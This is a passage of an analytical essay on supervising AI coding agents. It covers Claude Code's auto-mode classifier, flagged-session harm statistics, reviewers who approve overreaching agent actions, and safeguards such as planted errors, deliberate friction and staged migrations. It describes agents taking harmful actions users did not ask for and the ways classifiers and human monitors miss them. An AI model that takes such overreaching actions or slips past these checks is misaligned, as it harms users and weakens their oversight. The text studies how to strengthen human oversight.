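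Checking actions one at a time can also miss their combined effect. Sending a regional manager the customer list for one region may be fine, but sending all twenty lists to the same person gives that person the whole customer database. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes an experiment in which 80 volunteers approved or denied an agent's actions using one of four displays, one of which organised the evidence around the cumulative consequence. For the migration, a check on the total number of records moved or deleted would complement the check on each command.

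### The comparison of flagged sessions

Anthropic compared flagged sessions from real projects and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto-mode sessions. All the sessions came from accounts that had opted in to such analysis. The severity scale ran from 0, for a fully reversible change on the user's own machine, to 10, for irreversible harm to a whole company, and "serious" meant 7 or more. Auto mode also did better at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

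These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flag. In an invented example, each mode has 100,000 sessions, 63 of which involve serious harm. If the systems flag 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto-mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares are 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the modes are equally safe.

Users chose which mode to use, which could bias the result in either direction. Manual approval would look worse than it is if they kept it for riskier work, and auto mode would look worse than it is if they used it for longer jobs, where more can go wrong. The comparison cannot separate the effect of the mode from these differences in the work.

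Randomly assigning new users to a mode and counting harm across all their sessions would show the effect more directly. Anthropic could also compare how harm changed in two groups of users, since it made auto mode the default on some plans in August 2026 and kept manual approval on others for longer. Until it publishes a comparison like these, the figures are consistent with auto mode preventing harm but do not establish it.

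### Review of work that has not taken effect

If an agent can only propose changes, a reviewer has time to think, because nothing happens until someone accepts them. Adobe uses auto mode this way for pricing and promotional pages covering more than 90 countries. Agents build and check the pages, and engineers review the finished changes. For the migration, the agent could complete the new database and rehearse the switch on a copy of the shop before the engineer approves anything.

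Review still takes time and attention. Wilmers and colleagues calculate that even Anthropic's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Reviewers also tend to miss faults that cause no visible failure. Mitchell and colleagues recommend having the agent finish a logical unit of work, then present the related changes together. For the migration, this could be one page on how the customer table changed, with automated comparisons of the two databases and a sample of records that the engineer picks herself. If delivery times are off by an hour, comparing values will reveal the error even though the row counts match.

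The rehearsal cannot reproduce real customers paying through real banks. The engineer can reduce the remaining risk by moving 1% of customers first and waiting a day. A fault then affects far fewer people, and she can stop before moving the rest.

### Handing the hardest cases to someone who has been away

These designs may only postpone the rescue. If the classifier blocks an agent three times in a row or twenty times in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. So after a long time away, the user has to deal with an action the agent could neither get approved nor replace. This looks very much like the arrangement Bainbridge criticised.

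One difference from a car is that the blocked action has not happened yet, so a deletion can wait while the engineer finds out why the agent attempted it. But if the block comes while payments are failing, the company needs a default action agreed in advance.

The blocked action may also not be hard to judge. According to Anthropic's documentation, repeated blocks usually mean that the classifier lacks information about the company's systems, such as whether a storage location belongs to the company. The engineer knows this, so she can answer without reconstructing the whole job.

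Prompts after a block also deserve more attention than routine ones. If 20 of every 10,000 actions are dangerous, the error rates Anthropic reported in March imply that the classifier would block about 17 of them, along with about 40 harmless actions. About 30% of blocked actions would be dangerous, compared with 0.2% of all actions, so a user who knows this has a good reason to read the prompt. But the other 70% would be harmless, so users could still get into the habit of approving blocked actions.

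That habit would matter because approving the prompted action also restarts auto mode. In Yan's experiment, another group used an automated reviewer, which referred all seven overreaching actions to the participants. The participants approved these actions 46% of the time. The reviewer would have stopped all seven if it had refused them itself, so referring a decision to a person can weaken a check that was working.

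When Claude Code runs unattended and nobody can answer a prompt, it skips the blocked action and carries on. This is safer for a deletion, but it may leave a migration incomplete. When users are present, Claude Code could require them to type the exact action they are authorising instead of clicking to approve it. That would take a few seconds and make a reflexive approval less likely.

Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even though people caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands in its own trial. One possible defense is that an engineer checking five commands that affect her own database is in a very different position from a paid tester facing a fiftieth prompt. A cloud engineer at the software company Gusto switches out of auto mode when a session touches live infrastructure and verifies each action by hand.

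But the testers did little better early in a session, so being fresh is not enough. The engineer also needs time, knowledge of the system and a clear account of what the command will do. If she leaves auto mode, her review replaces the classifier's instead of adding to it. Suppose she misses 10% of dangerous commands and the classifier misses 11%. If their errors are independent and either can block a command, together they miss only about 1%, so the most consequential commands would benefit from both checks.

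### Keeping the person able to help

Some cases will still reach a person, so it is worth making that person more likely to be attentive and competent. Mitchell and colleagues propose ways to keep people engaged and to help them return faster when they do disengage. They draw many of these ideas from other fields or infer them from gaps in the literature, so the proposals still need to be tested.

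They recommend deliberate friction, which makes the supervisor think before she approves. She might record her own view before seeing the agent's, or say what evidence would change her mind. Friction on every command would only add to her fatigue, so it makes sense to reserve it for actions like the switch and the final deletion.

Writing down a view beforehand may not stop an agent from changing it. When participants in the trial by Herdagdelen and colleagues had already taken a side, an agent favouring the other side raised the rate of switching by 53 percentage points. Those decisions had no single right answer, though, whereas an order count does. If the engineer writes down that the new database should contain 48,210 orders and the agent reports 47,900, she has a discrepancy to investigate.

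Planted errors can show whether a supervisor is still paying attention. The company inserts a known mistake, makes sure that approving it does no harm, and sees whether she catches it. Even a few planted errors are informative. If there are three, a careful reviewer who misses one error in ten would miss at least two of them about 3% of the time, while a reviewer who misses 86.4%, as the testers did, would do so about 95% of the time. After a poor result, the company could give the supervisor a break, a different task or retraining.

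Measuring how well people supervise is also workplace surveillance. Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could use the data to judge staff, and that people may learn to perform well on the measure without supervising any better. An engineer who expects planted errors may become good at spotting artificial ones. The company should therefore vary the planted errors and base them on real incidents.

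Breaks, rotation and shifts do not depend on a tired person noticing that they are tired. With shifts, someone is also awake to answer an agent that runs overnight. But each change of supervisor creates another handover, and the new supervisor needs time to get a feel for the job, as Bainbridge's operators did. Changing supervisors between jobs, or at a natural pause in the migration, would be less disruptive than changing them during the switch.

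Training can teach supervisors which errors to expect and how to tell a fluent report from a correct one. Warnings alone may do little, since developers who had heard of problems with agents reported approving more actions without close review. Practice addresses the possible loss of skill more directly. The engineer could migrate a small copy of the database by hand every few months and then restore it from a backup. This keeps her familiar with the steps and shows whether the backup works and how long restoring it takes.

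Companies may resist paying for this, and users may also object. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that people dislike systems designed to reduce their reliance on AI. They suggest removing productivity targets that discourage scrutiny and choosing overseers who don't benefit when the agent's work is approved. If the retailer rewards the engineer for finishing the migration by Friday, she has a reason to approve the switch on Thursday night, so it would be better for a second engineer without that deadline to authorise it.
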